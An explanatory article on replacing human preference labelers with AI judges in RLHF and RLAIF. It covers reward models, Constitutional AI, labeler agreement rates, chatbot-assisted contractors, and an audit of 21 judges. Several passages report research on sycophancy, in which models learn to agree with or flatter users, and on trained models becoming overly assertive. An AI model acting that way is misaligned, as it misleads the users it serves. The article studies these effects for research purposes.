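# What Changes When AI Judges Replace Human Preference Labelers

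## How people and AI judges turn written rules into training labels

Companies that build AI assistants start with a language model that can continue text, then train it further on preference labels. Each label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater judged better. At first the raters were people, whom companies paid to apply written guidelines. Training on their labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it now has its own textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

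Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same procedure but replaces the human rater with a language model, called an AI judge. The judge reads the rules and the two answers, then gives the label. Much of the attraction is price. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. So far, AI judges have only partly replaced human raters. Lambert writes in lecture slides that machine-written text has largely won as a source of example answers for models to imitate, but calls the picture for preference labels "mixed".

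### One prompt and two answers

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the assistant produces two answers. Answer A is a one-line stock refusal. Answer B also declines, but explains that the break-in would invade the neighbor's privacy and could bring legal trouble. Under the written rule, the rater must choose the less harmful answer.

A human labeler reads all this and picks one, say B. That click is the preference label. By itself it does little for training, because the model will go on to write a great many answers that nobody has compared. So developers use the labels to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, r. For each labeled pair, training lowers the quantity

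−log σ(r(B) − r(A))

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value σ(r(B) − r(A)) is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a rater prefers B. (Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes it as the typical basis for reward models.) If the two scores are equal, the estimate is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If B scores two points higher, the estimate is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Training therefore pushes B's score up and A's down, and since one network scores everything, the push also reaches other refusals that give reasons.

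Reinforcement learning comes last. The assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise training can produce text that scores well but reads badly. If enough labelers made the same choice as this one, the trained assistant tends to explain its refusals.

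OpenAI described how people turn written rules into training labels in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on its InstructGPT models. The company hired about 40 contractors, screening them partly on how often they agreed with its researchers. The contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, so about 33,000 prompts yielded many more comparisons. Labelers could mark ties, skip prompts whose task was very unclear, and ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

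### From a judge's probabilities to a label

An AI judge gets the rule, the prompt and both answers as one piece of text. In the format Lee and colleagues used, the text opens with instructions, may include a few worked examples, then gives the two numbered answers and ends with a phrase like "Preferred Response=". The language model then computes a probability for every possible next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. The researchers took only the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescaled them to add up to one.

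Suppose the judge sees the wifi question with A first and assigns a probability of 0.15 to "1" and 0.45 to "2" (the numbers are invented). Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B. A judge can favor an answer because of where it appears, so Lee and colleagues ran each pair again in the opposite order. If B's rescaled score is 0.60 this time, the label is the average of the two runs, 0.675 for B and 0.325 for A.

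The AI judge's label is a fraction, while a human labeler's click is all or nothing. The reward model fits a label of 0.675 best when it scores B about 0.73 above A, and any wider gap increases the loss. A click for B counts as 1, which no finite gap fits exactly, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. In human data, opposite clicks from other labelers on similar pairs keep the gap from growing indefinitely. A single label from the judge can therefore record uncertainty that human data records through disagreement between labels.

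In the example, the judge put 0.40 of its probability on tokens other than "1" and "2", and the rescaling discarded it. That probability could have been on tokens that begin a sentence saying both answers are equally harmless. A label of 0.5 can come from a judge that finds the answers equally good, or from one that gives 0.9 to whichever answer comes first, because the two runs cancel out. An AI judge has no equivalent of the InstructGPT labeler's skip button and chat room unless somebody builds one.

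Developers can have the judge write out its reasoning before it chooses. They can also skip the reward model. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate single answers from 1 to 10 during training, weighted each possible score by its probability, and used the result directly as the reward.

### Constitutional AI

According to a Manning textbook chapter on machine-made training data, Constitutional AI was the earliest large-scale use of such data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm.

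The human labeling that AI judges replaced was only loosely guided. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful reply, which steered the conversation toward harmful content. This produced about 44,000 comparisons on harm.

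Constitutional AI replaced those intuitions with 16 written principles. First, a model trained to be helpful but not harmless answered a provocative prompt, criticized its answer in light of a principle, and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained a new model on the rewrites. That model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 provocative prompts, 42,496 of them written by people and the rest by a language model. For each pair, the software picked one of the 16 principles at random and asked a judge model which answer fit it better, as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B). The software then rescaled the judge's probabilities for the two options and used them as the label.

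The judge applied only one randomly drawn principle to each pair, so any single label depended partly on chance. Under one principle, the judge picks the answer that is "most helpful, honest, and harmless", which favors B on the wifi question. Under another, it avoids answers that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive", which might count against B's warning about the law. Under a third, it compares the answers for toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias. That principle has no bearing on wifi, yet the judge still had to divide its probability between (A) and (B). He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) compare the method to a legal system in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* and point out that it includes no explicit check that a rule applies to the case. Over the whole dataset the effects of the draws average out to some degree, and Bai and colleagues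 reported that mixing principles gave a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout.

They also tried having the judge reason step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, which drove the probabilities close to 0 or 1, and models trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. To correct this, they clamped every such label to between 0.40 and 0.60, which kept the judge's choice but removed most of its confidence. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a gap of about 4.6 points between the two answers' scores, while a label of 0.60 trains it toward a gap of 0.4.

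People still did much of the work. Human labelers supplied all 135,296 comparisons on helpfulness, about 43 percent of the data that went into the final reward model. Researchers wrote the examples that showed the judge its task, and they wrote the principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way. The judge that reasoned step by step had been trained on human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers compared the finished models. Lee and colleagues later trained reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization on AI labels alone.

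### Inherited, removed, amplified or introduced

Evaluating a replacement requires comparing the AI judge with the people it replaced on each kind of failure, with both labeling the same items under the same rules. A failure is *inherited* if the judge shows it about as much as the human labelers did, and *removed* if the judge shows clearly less of it. It is *amplified* if the judge shows more of it, or if it grows when a model trains on the labels. It is *introduced* if the human labelers had no comparable failure.

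"About" and "clearly" need to be defined with numbers. On 200 comparisons, an error rate of 30 percent is uncertain by roughly six percentage points either way, so a judge that errs on 26 percent has not been shown to remove any errors.

The direction of errors matters as well as their rate. According to a rule of thumb in Manning's chapter, human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data is the reverse. A reward model fits thousands of labels at once, so errors that point in all directions largely cancel, but the model learns errors that point the same way. A judge could therefore have the same error rate as people and do more damage. Lee and colleagues warn of this kind of outcome, in which a judge's biases pass into the labels and training amplifies them.

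Constitutional AI does not isolate the effect of replacing human labelers with an AI judge, because the rules and the answers being judged changed too. Anthropic's earlier assistant, trained on human labels for harm, often gave evasive answers, while the one trained on AI labels almost never did. But the crowdworkers who supplied the human labels had been asked which reply was more harmful, and an evasive reply never is. Bai and colleagues name this request as one possible cause of the evasiveness. The AI judge worked from 16 written principles, three of which asked for helpfulness as well as harmlessness. It also saw different answers, written by a model whose training on rewrites had already made evasion rare. The crowdworkers who compared the finished models also had new instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. To isolate the judge's effect, someone would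 have to give people the same pairs and the same 16 principles.

Lee and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. Using existing sets of answer pairs, they trained one reward model on the original human labels and another on an AI judge's labels for the same pairs. However, the people had labeled the pairs earlier, under different instructions from those in the judge's prompt.

### Why "the same rules" are rarely the same

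Human labelers rely on more than written instructions. In the InstructGPT project, labelers were also screened, trained and given answers in a chat room, and OpenAI amended the instructions when they proved confusing or inconsistent. Labelers were told to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The paper excerpts the evaluation instructions, so anyone who pasted them into an AI judge's prompt to reproduce the training labels would give it the reverse order of priorities.

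A judge's prompt can be very short by comparison. In one harmlessness prompt from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge must answer yes or no to whether a response is offensive, aids a dangerous or illegal act, or gives consequential advice without care. Another prompt, for answers on the forum site Reddit, has the judge predict which of two answers readers would upvote and "Output 1 or 2". This is a forecast of what other people will like more than a rule about quality.

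Some developers give AI judges the guideline written for human annotators. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from mixed human and AI labels, judges received the annotators' guideline plus up to eight labeled examples. The developers cut the sentences about using language models and, for judges that could not browse, those about web search. The cuts were sensible, but when the guideline says to prefer the accurate answer, a person can check with a search engine, while a judge that cannot browse has to rely on its memory. The deleted sentences about language models also suggest that the "human" labels had some help from AI.

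The wording of a judge's instructions may not matter much on average. When Lee and colleagues replaced a simple request for the better answer with detailed instructions like those given to human labelers, the judge's agreement with human labels on summaries rose from 76.1 to 77.4 percent, and on dialogue it changed by less than a point. Most of the judge's standards for a good answer seem to have been in place before it received the detailed instructions. But small shifts can change which judge looks best. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, the same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. A developer who picks a judge using one prompt and runs it with another may therefore not have picked the best one.

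The rules have also grown longer. In 2022 a judge saw a principle of a sentence or two. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a document that explains its reasons, and said that its Claude models use the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, put the document's length at over 35,000 tokens. Anthropic's announcement does not explain how such a long document is applied to a single comparison.

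The rules a rater sees may also differ from the published rulebook. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public statement of how its models should behave as written mainly for people, without the full details of training or some internal policy distinctions. Someone checking an AI judge that replaces human labelers needs the exact prompt the judge received, the version of the guidelines in force when the human labels were made, and whatever the labelers were told in the chat room.

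## Measuring the human labelers before replacing them

An AI judge that disagrees with 24 percent of human preference labels may still be more accurate than the people who gave them. That depends on how often the labelers were wrong, which a developer can estimate from how often they disagree with each other.

In the simplest case, every comparison has one right answer and each labeler finds it with probability p, independently of everyone else. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

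p² + (1 − p)²

Published projects often report that labelers agree with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons, which implies that each labeler is right about 84 percent of the time. Even a perfect judge would then match a single human label only 84 percent of the time, because the other 16 percent of labels are mistakes. A judge that contradicts 24 percent of the labels would be right on about 88 percent of comparisons, slightly more often than the labelers. If the labelers agreed with each other 90 percent of the time, each would be right about 95 percent of the time, and the same judge would be right on only 79 percent of comparisons.

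The estimate goes wrong when labelers share a mistake. If nine in ten labelers prefer a fluent answer that contains a false date, two labelers chosen at random will agree 82 percent of the time, even though only 10 percent of the labels are correct. High agreement therefore rules out much random error but not systematic error, which pushes many labels the same way. The formula also assumes that a right answer exists, but on some pairs people want different things.

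### How three projects chose and checked their labelers

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues paid freelancers to pick the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. The researchers mixed in items they had already labeled. A researcher and a labeler picked the same summary only 38 percent of the time. The trained model wrote summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor.

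In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid repeating earlier problems with labeling. The OpenAI team first compared many summaries themselves, hired a few labelers, and discussed disagreements before writing instructions for a larger group. New labelers went through paid training on shared examples, and on some of these the researchers immediately showed them which summary they had chosen and why. The team kept labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It paid by the hour, so labelers didn't earn more by rushing.

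Before seeing the original post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguous wording that someone who already knew the post might miss. They then chose a summary using a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10 and 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the team could compare labelers. In most batches, the team also repeated one type of comparison, model summaries against human-written ones, to detect gradual changes in labelers' standards. The preference rate stayed roughly constant.

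OpenAI screened candidate labelers for InstructGPT on four criteria. It measured how often they agreed with researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers, with a loose cutoff of 75 percent for each. It also assessed the quality of the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked them for which topics and cultural groups they could recognize sensitive speech.

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind wrote 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice," for the dialogue agent Sparrow and had people label one rule at a time. They recruited native English speakers in the United Kingdom with at least an undergraduate degree. Raters practiced on five to ten tasks with explained answers, and the team used rating data only from people who passed at least 75 percent of its comprehension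 checks. Some raters picked the best of several answers, while others tried to get Sparrow to break a particular rule and then judged whether it had.

The following figures come from Stiennon and colleagues, Glaese and colleagues, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Project | Who agreed, and on what | Agreement |
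|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Labelers with researchers, on one subset | 77% ± 2 |
| Summarization | Researchers with each other, on the same subset | 73% ± 4 |
| Summarization | Labelers with researchers, estimated for all training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Summarization | Labelers with each other, on training data | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Screened labelers with each other | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened labelers with each other | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
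| Sparrow | Raters with each other, best of three answers | 67%, alpha 0.44 |
| Sparrow | Raters with each other, whether any specific harm rule was broken | alpha 0.53 |
| Sparrow | Raters with each other, whether a general harm rule was broken | alpha 0.37 |

The percentages are not directly comparable because two raters who guess agree half the time when there are two answers and a third of the time when there are three. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Sparrow's 67 percent is about 0.5 and 73 percent on a two-way choice is 0.46, so the two groups did about equally well. The projects also dropped hard cases before calculating agreement. Stiennon and colleagues excluded comparisons where either person was indifferent, and Glaese and colleagues discarded ties and ratings of "unsure". An AI judge that has to label every pair will look worse than these people unless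 it is scored on the same subset.

The difficulty of the comparison affects agreement more than any of the differences between projects. In the summarization work, agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent, for the weakest labelers comparing two summaries by the same trained model, to about 85 percent, for the best labelers on the easiest pairs. A developer who measures people on easy pairs and the judge on hard ones could find a 20-point gap even if the judge labels as well as the people do.

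### How much of the disagreement is random

Stiennon and colleagues ran a check that helps separate carelessness from real differences of opinion. Where they had enough labels, they took the majority choice of three labelers, which raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. If labelers and researchers all err independently at the same rate, the formula above predicts 78 percent. If all the disagreement came from pairs on which opinion splits evenly, a majority of three would be as arbitrary as a single label, and agreement would stay at 72 percent. The result is close to the first prediction, so much of the disagreement was probably error that more labels would remove. The test can't detect mistakes that labelers and researchers share.

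Discussion helped even more. Researchers agreed with each other on 65 to 80 percent of summary comparisons when they judged alone, and on about 95 percent of the comparisons they had discussed. Some of that increase may be conformity, but people also overlook things that others catch. In one exchange among Sparrow's developers, one misread an answer, a second corrected the mistake and called the answer pretty good, and a third noticed a different flaw.

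Despite these benefits, both OpenAI projects usually bought only one label per comparison, to get more comparisons for the money. This may have been sensible for training. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model got worse when they removed low-confidence labels, and that removing the labelers who agreed least with researchers did not help. But a single label can't show whether a second person would have chosen differently.

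InstructGPT's unscreened labelers agreed with each other more often than its screened ones, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence of careful selection. The figures don't show that screening did harm, because the unscreened group produced no training data and the two groups may therefore have judged pairs of different difficulty.

Vague rules also cause some of the human labelers' errors. Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against each rule. On the same conversations, alpha was 0.53 when the researchers combined the answers about specific harms and 0.37 when they used the single rule against "statements that could be considered harmful". More specific rules would therefore have helped human labelers too.

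### Mistakes that labelers share

Confident wording misleads people. Hosking and colleagues (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated answers with varying degrees of assertiveness and complexity and asked people to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted the marking, and people also preferred the more assertive answers. Overall preference scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. The researchers found preliminary signs that training on such preferences makes models more assertive. (The human liking for longer answers is a similar problem, and a later section covers it.)

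People also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) described each pair of answers in Anthropic's human-labeled helpfulness data by 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted the labeler's choice when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, though more truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

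Those labels are now more than four years old, and new public measurements of human labelers are scarce. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, October 2026) provides one. It reanalyzes Anthropic's labels and adds two other collections. One contains votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The other, Community Alignment, has labels from annotators in five countries. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation.

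In Anthropic's data, labelers preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The preference was often justified, since an answer should agree with a user who is right. But even when users made false claims about moral or personal matters, labelers favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, they favored the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

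This weakens the common account in which human labelers like to hear agreement and models learn flattery from them. Only some groups of labelers prefer agreement, and only under some instructions and on some kinds of claim. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, while Anthropic's crowdworkers were asked to imagine they had written the request. Unlike Sharma and colleagues, however, the Meta team did not control for the answers' other features in this comparison, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was better written. Their measurement of human bias also relies on an AI judge, although that judge matched the majority of three human raters on 92 percent of test items, and the gaps were in the same direction with two other AI graders.

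Labelers can't be relied on to notice this bias in themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

Some shared errors come from the instructions. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward humility about what a model can know, and suspected that this was partly why the trained model hedged on simple questions. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Other errors come from gaps in the instructions. Mu and colleagues (2024), working on rule-based rewards at OpenAI, reported that labelers filled such gaps with their own preferences. The InstructGPT evaluation guidelines encouraged this, telling labelers to settle borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive.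 At DeepMind, many of the people who picked Sparrow's best answers had never worked on the rule-rating task, and Glaese and colleagues thought they might be choosing rule-breaking answers without knowing it.

### Contractors who use AI

The workforce has changed since these projects. InstructGPT's labelers came through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Fortune (2025) reported that by June 2025 Scale was recruiting contractors with doctorates and nursing degrees, and OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor. Agreement rates from 2020 and 2022 are a poor guide to how these newer labelers perform, and researchers can no longer safely assume that every label they submit is their own.

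In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published Cox (2026), *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a report on the contractors who read and rate real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. Cox (2026), *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, followed eight days later. Cox had internal documents and interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects. Two of them said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

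Dismissals show that some contractors broke the rule, but nobody has published how common this is, and the number who went undetected could be small or large. Cox obtained instructions that tell reviewers to judge the overall pattern and avoid AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, and work finished very quickly. Except for speed, these signs appear only in written comments, and a click on answer A looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it.

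Even a small amount of copying from a chatbot could mislead an evaluation of an AI judge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that honest labelers agree with the judge, and with each other, 73 percent of the time. One label in five comes from a chatbot that agrees with the judge 95 percent of the time and with honest labelers 73 percent of the time. Agreement between the judge and the "human" labels rises to about 77 percent, while agreement among the labelers rises by only about one point. The judge then appears to predict people's preferences better than other people do. Any mistakes it shares with the chatbot will also look inherited from people, when they may have come from AI.

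Contractors can also make a baseline unreliable without using AI. Another person who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Motivation may be part of the problem. According to a WIRED report excerpted on Slashdot, the contractor GlobalLogic seemed to be using human raters to train a Google system that would rate answers in their place.

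### Measuring the baseline

The sample should come from the pairs that the judge will have to label, including the hard ones. At least two people should label each pair independently, using the same written rules as the judge, and they should be able to record ties, skips and doubts. When agreement is near 73 percent, the result is uncertain by about four percentage points either way with 400 pairs and about three with 1,000. The results should include both the raw agreement rate and a chance-corrected figure. Ratings on a scale need a different measure from two-way choices, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the options and their assumptions.

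Training examples should stay out of this sample. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) discusses questions with known answers that give workers feedback as they go, and warns that the choice of examples can introduce bias. If the cautious answer is correct in most training examples, labelers may learn to pick it.

A team can estimate random error by collecting a third label for each pair and checking whether the majority agrees with an expert more often than a single labeler does. The labelers can then discuss some of their disagreements. *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, 2021) describes a systematic procedure for this. If one labeler says "I missed that," the disagreement counts as a random error. If both can still defend their choices from the text of the rule, the rule may be unclear, and neither label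 should count as a mistake. The team should keep the labels from before the discussion, because the judge is replacing people who work alone.

Measuring labelers' systematic errors requires pairs in which the correct answer is known. A test could use 200 answers that contain a factual mistake, each written in a plain and a confident version. Both versions are paired with the same correct answer, and no labeler sees both. If labelers choose the mistaken answer 20 percent of the time in its plain version and 35 percent in its confident one, wording accounts for 15 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about nine. The same design can test for flattery by changing the user's stated opinion between versions. Running the AI judge on the same pairs allows a direct comparison of its biases with the labelers'.

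Researchers can check for AI use by having some of the labelers judge a random share of the pairs under supervision and without a chatbot. If unsupervised labels match the AI judge noticeably more often than supervised ones do, the human baseline probably contains AI labels. Giving the same pairs to several labelers can expose other problems. Where careful labelers agree with each other 73 percent of the time, someone who clicks at random will agree with them about half the time, and someone who reliably picks the worse answer will agree only about 27 percent of the time.

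Finally, teams should store every label separately, with an anonymous labeler ID, the version of the rules, the time taken and any comment. A 50–50 split can come from people who were all unsure or from two groups that were each certain of opposite answers, and an average hides the difference. This matters especially for safety, because *Nuanced Safety in Generative AI* (2025) notes that safety judgments vary significantly between individuals and groups. Labeler IDs also allow tests that nobody planned at the start, such as whether a reward model can predict the choices of people it hasn't learned from. OpenAI divided InstructGPT's labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the people they had learned from 72.4 percent of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time.

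## Testing whether the judge agrees with people

Developers usually test an AI judge on pairs that people have already labeled and count how often it makes the same choice. Lee and colleagues did this with summaries of Reddit posts. With its best prompt, their largest judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2, matched the human label on 78.0 percent of pairs. They compared this with the 73 to 77 percent agreement that Stiennon and colleagues had estimated among people, and concluded that the judge did well in absolute terms.

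The comparison favors the judge because the human figures include harder pairs. Lee and colleagues kept only summary pairs on which the labeler had been very confident, choosing 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. In the earlier project, the best labelers agreed with researchers about 85 percent of the time on the easiest pairs, so people might well have beaten the judge's 78 percent on the filtered set. Lee and colleagues did not filter the dialogue pairs this way, and their best prompts reached 69.1 percent on helpfulness and 72.1 percent on harmlessness.

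The size of the judge made a large difference. On summaries, a smaller version of PaLM 2 matched 73.8 percent of the human labels and the smallest matched 62.7 percent, where random guessing would match 50 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that position bias, which was stronger in the smaller models, explains part of the drop.

### How much the instructions steered the judge

The wording of the instructions mattered much less. Detailed instructions raised agreement on summaries by 1.3 points over a short request. On dialogue, they lowered agreement from 67.8 to 67.6 percent for helpfulness and raised it from 69.4 to 70.1 percent for harmlessness. Each figure is based on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, so differences this small could be mostly chance.

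Agreement rates can't establish that the judge ignored the written rules, because changes toward and away from the human labels offset each other. Suppose the detailed instructions changed the judge's choice on 113 of 1,000 summary pairs, 63 times toward the human label and 50 times away from it. Agreement would rise by 1.3 points, the same as if the instructions had changed only 13 choices, all toward the human label.

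The human labels are also a poor test of whether a judge follows rules. Anthropic's crowdworkers labeled the dialogue pairs largely by intuition and never saw the detailed instructions a judge might be given. A judge that followed such instructions carefully would not necessarily agree with the crowdworkers more often.

A developer can test how well instructions steer a judge by changing a rule so that the correct label reverses on some pairs. For example, the instructions can first ask for the more detailed summary and then for the less detailed one. A judge that follows them should switch its choice on nearly every pair where the amount of detail clearly differs. The share of these labels that stays the same shows how much the judge relies on its default standard for a good summary.

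Worked examples changed the judge's agreement with people more than instructions did, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. Adding two examples to the short prompt raised agreement on harmlessness from 69.4 to 72.1 percent. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed prompt lowered agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. Lee and colleagues also tried ten different examples, one at a time, with the short summary prompt, and none produced higher agreement than using no example.

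### From one judge in 2023 to 21 in 2026

The best-known early evidence for AI judges came from MT-Bench, in which human experts compared chatbots' answers in short conversations. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85 percent of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on 81 percent. Both figures exclude ties.

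A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random errors than they do. Under the previous section's model of independent errors, 81 percent agreement between experts implies that each expert was right about 89 percent of the time. GPT-4 would then have been right about 94 percent of the time. If GPT-4 shared some of the experts' mistakes, its accuracy could be lower.

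In June 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes published a much larger audit, *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. The models ranged from Mixtral 8x22B, released in April 2024, to several from March 2026. All used the same prompt template at temperature 0, which largely removes random variation from a model's output. Besides agreement, the researchers measured repeatability, position bias and length bias, which later sections cover.

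| Benchmark | What the label records | Pairs | Agreement, lowest to highest judge | Kappa, lowest to highest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which answer experts preferred | 2,391 | 78.8–85.1% | 0.38–0.51 |
| JudgeBench | Which answer is correct | 350 | 64.5–96.4% | 0.27–0.88 |
| RewardBench | Which answer was chosen over the other | 2,981 | 82.9–95.6% | 0.62–0.90 |

A judge that predicts human preferences well may be a bad choice for checking facts. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where it picked the correct answer only 66 percent of the time. Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The judges' MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences produce large changes in rank, but that doesn't fully explain Llama's result, because its agreement fell from 84 percent on MT-Bench to 66 percent on JudgeBench.

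Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning in most models that had it, to keep the judges comparable. The table's results may therefore not apply to a judge that reasons before choosing.

### Why 85 percent agreement came with a kappa of 0.48

Two raters who guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ is the rate that chance would produce, given how often each rater uses each label. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products gives pₑ. If both raters choose A half the time and B half the time, pₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. An agreement rate of 85 percent then gives a kappa of 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.70. With three equally common labels, pₑ falls to one third and the same 85 percent gives a kappa of about 0.78.

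Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's three labels (A, B and tie) as balanced and put chance agreement at about one third. Yet they report that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. These statements can't both be true if the figures cover the same pairs. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of 71 percent, and both raters would have to favor the same label, each choosing it more than four times in five.

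Ties probably explain the gap. The researchers calculated the agreement rate only on pairs where the human label was not a tie, but their kappa seems to cover all pairs. Suppose people label 1,000 comparisons and choose A 400 times, B 400 times and a tie 200 times. A judge that never calls a tie picks A and B 500 times each and matches people on 680 of the 800 untied pairs. The published agreement rate would be 85 percent, and kappa on those pairs would be 0.70. Over all 1,000 pairs, agreement is 68 percent, chance agreement is 40 percent, and kappa is 0.47.

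Kappa depends on how often people call ties. The same judge would have a kappa of 0.57 if people called ties on a tenth of the pairs and 0.35 if they did so on a third. All 21 reported values lie between those two.

The other benchmarks, whose labels include no ties, support this explanation. With two equally common labels, the gap between the agreement rate and kappa equals the disagreement rate, so 90 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.80 and a gap of 10 points. The average judge disagreed with 9 percent of RewardBench's labels and 21 percent of JudgeBench's, and the average reported gaps were close, at 10 and 24 points. On MT-Bench, the average judge disagreed with 17 percent of the untied labels, but the gap was 39 points. Recalculating kappa on only the untied pairs would show whether the explanation is correct.

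AI judges seem to call few ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 compared answers to real users' questions and labeled only 4.25 percent of single-turn queries as ties, a figure that includes cases where both answers were poor.

Norman and colleagues take the gap as evidence that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart. They are right that agreement rates should be corrected for chance, but most of the 39-point gap on MT-Bench probably comes from counting ties in only one of the two figures.

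Human experts get a kappa similar to the 21 judges' range of 0.38 to 0.51 when ties count, though that range looks mediocre on its own. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined a 120-item set from MT-Bench on which experts agreed with each other 66 percent of the time, giving a kappa of 0.49 in a version of the measure for more than two raters.

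Whether ties should count toward agreement depends on how the labels will be used. If a developer discards tied pairs before training, agreement on the untied pairs is the more useful figure. If the judge must label every pair, the developer also needs to know how it labels pairs that people would call ties.

### A fair comparison between the judge and a labeler

Researchers often measure a judge's agreement with the majority choice of several people, then compare it with the agreement rate between two individuals. This comparison favors the judge because a majority is less noisy than one person. If errors are independent, a labeler who matches one colleague on 73 percent of pairs would match the majority of three others on about 79 percent. A judge that also matches the majority on 79 percent of pairs is therefore as accurate as one labeler, even though it appears six points better.

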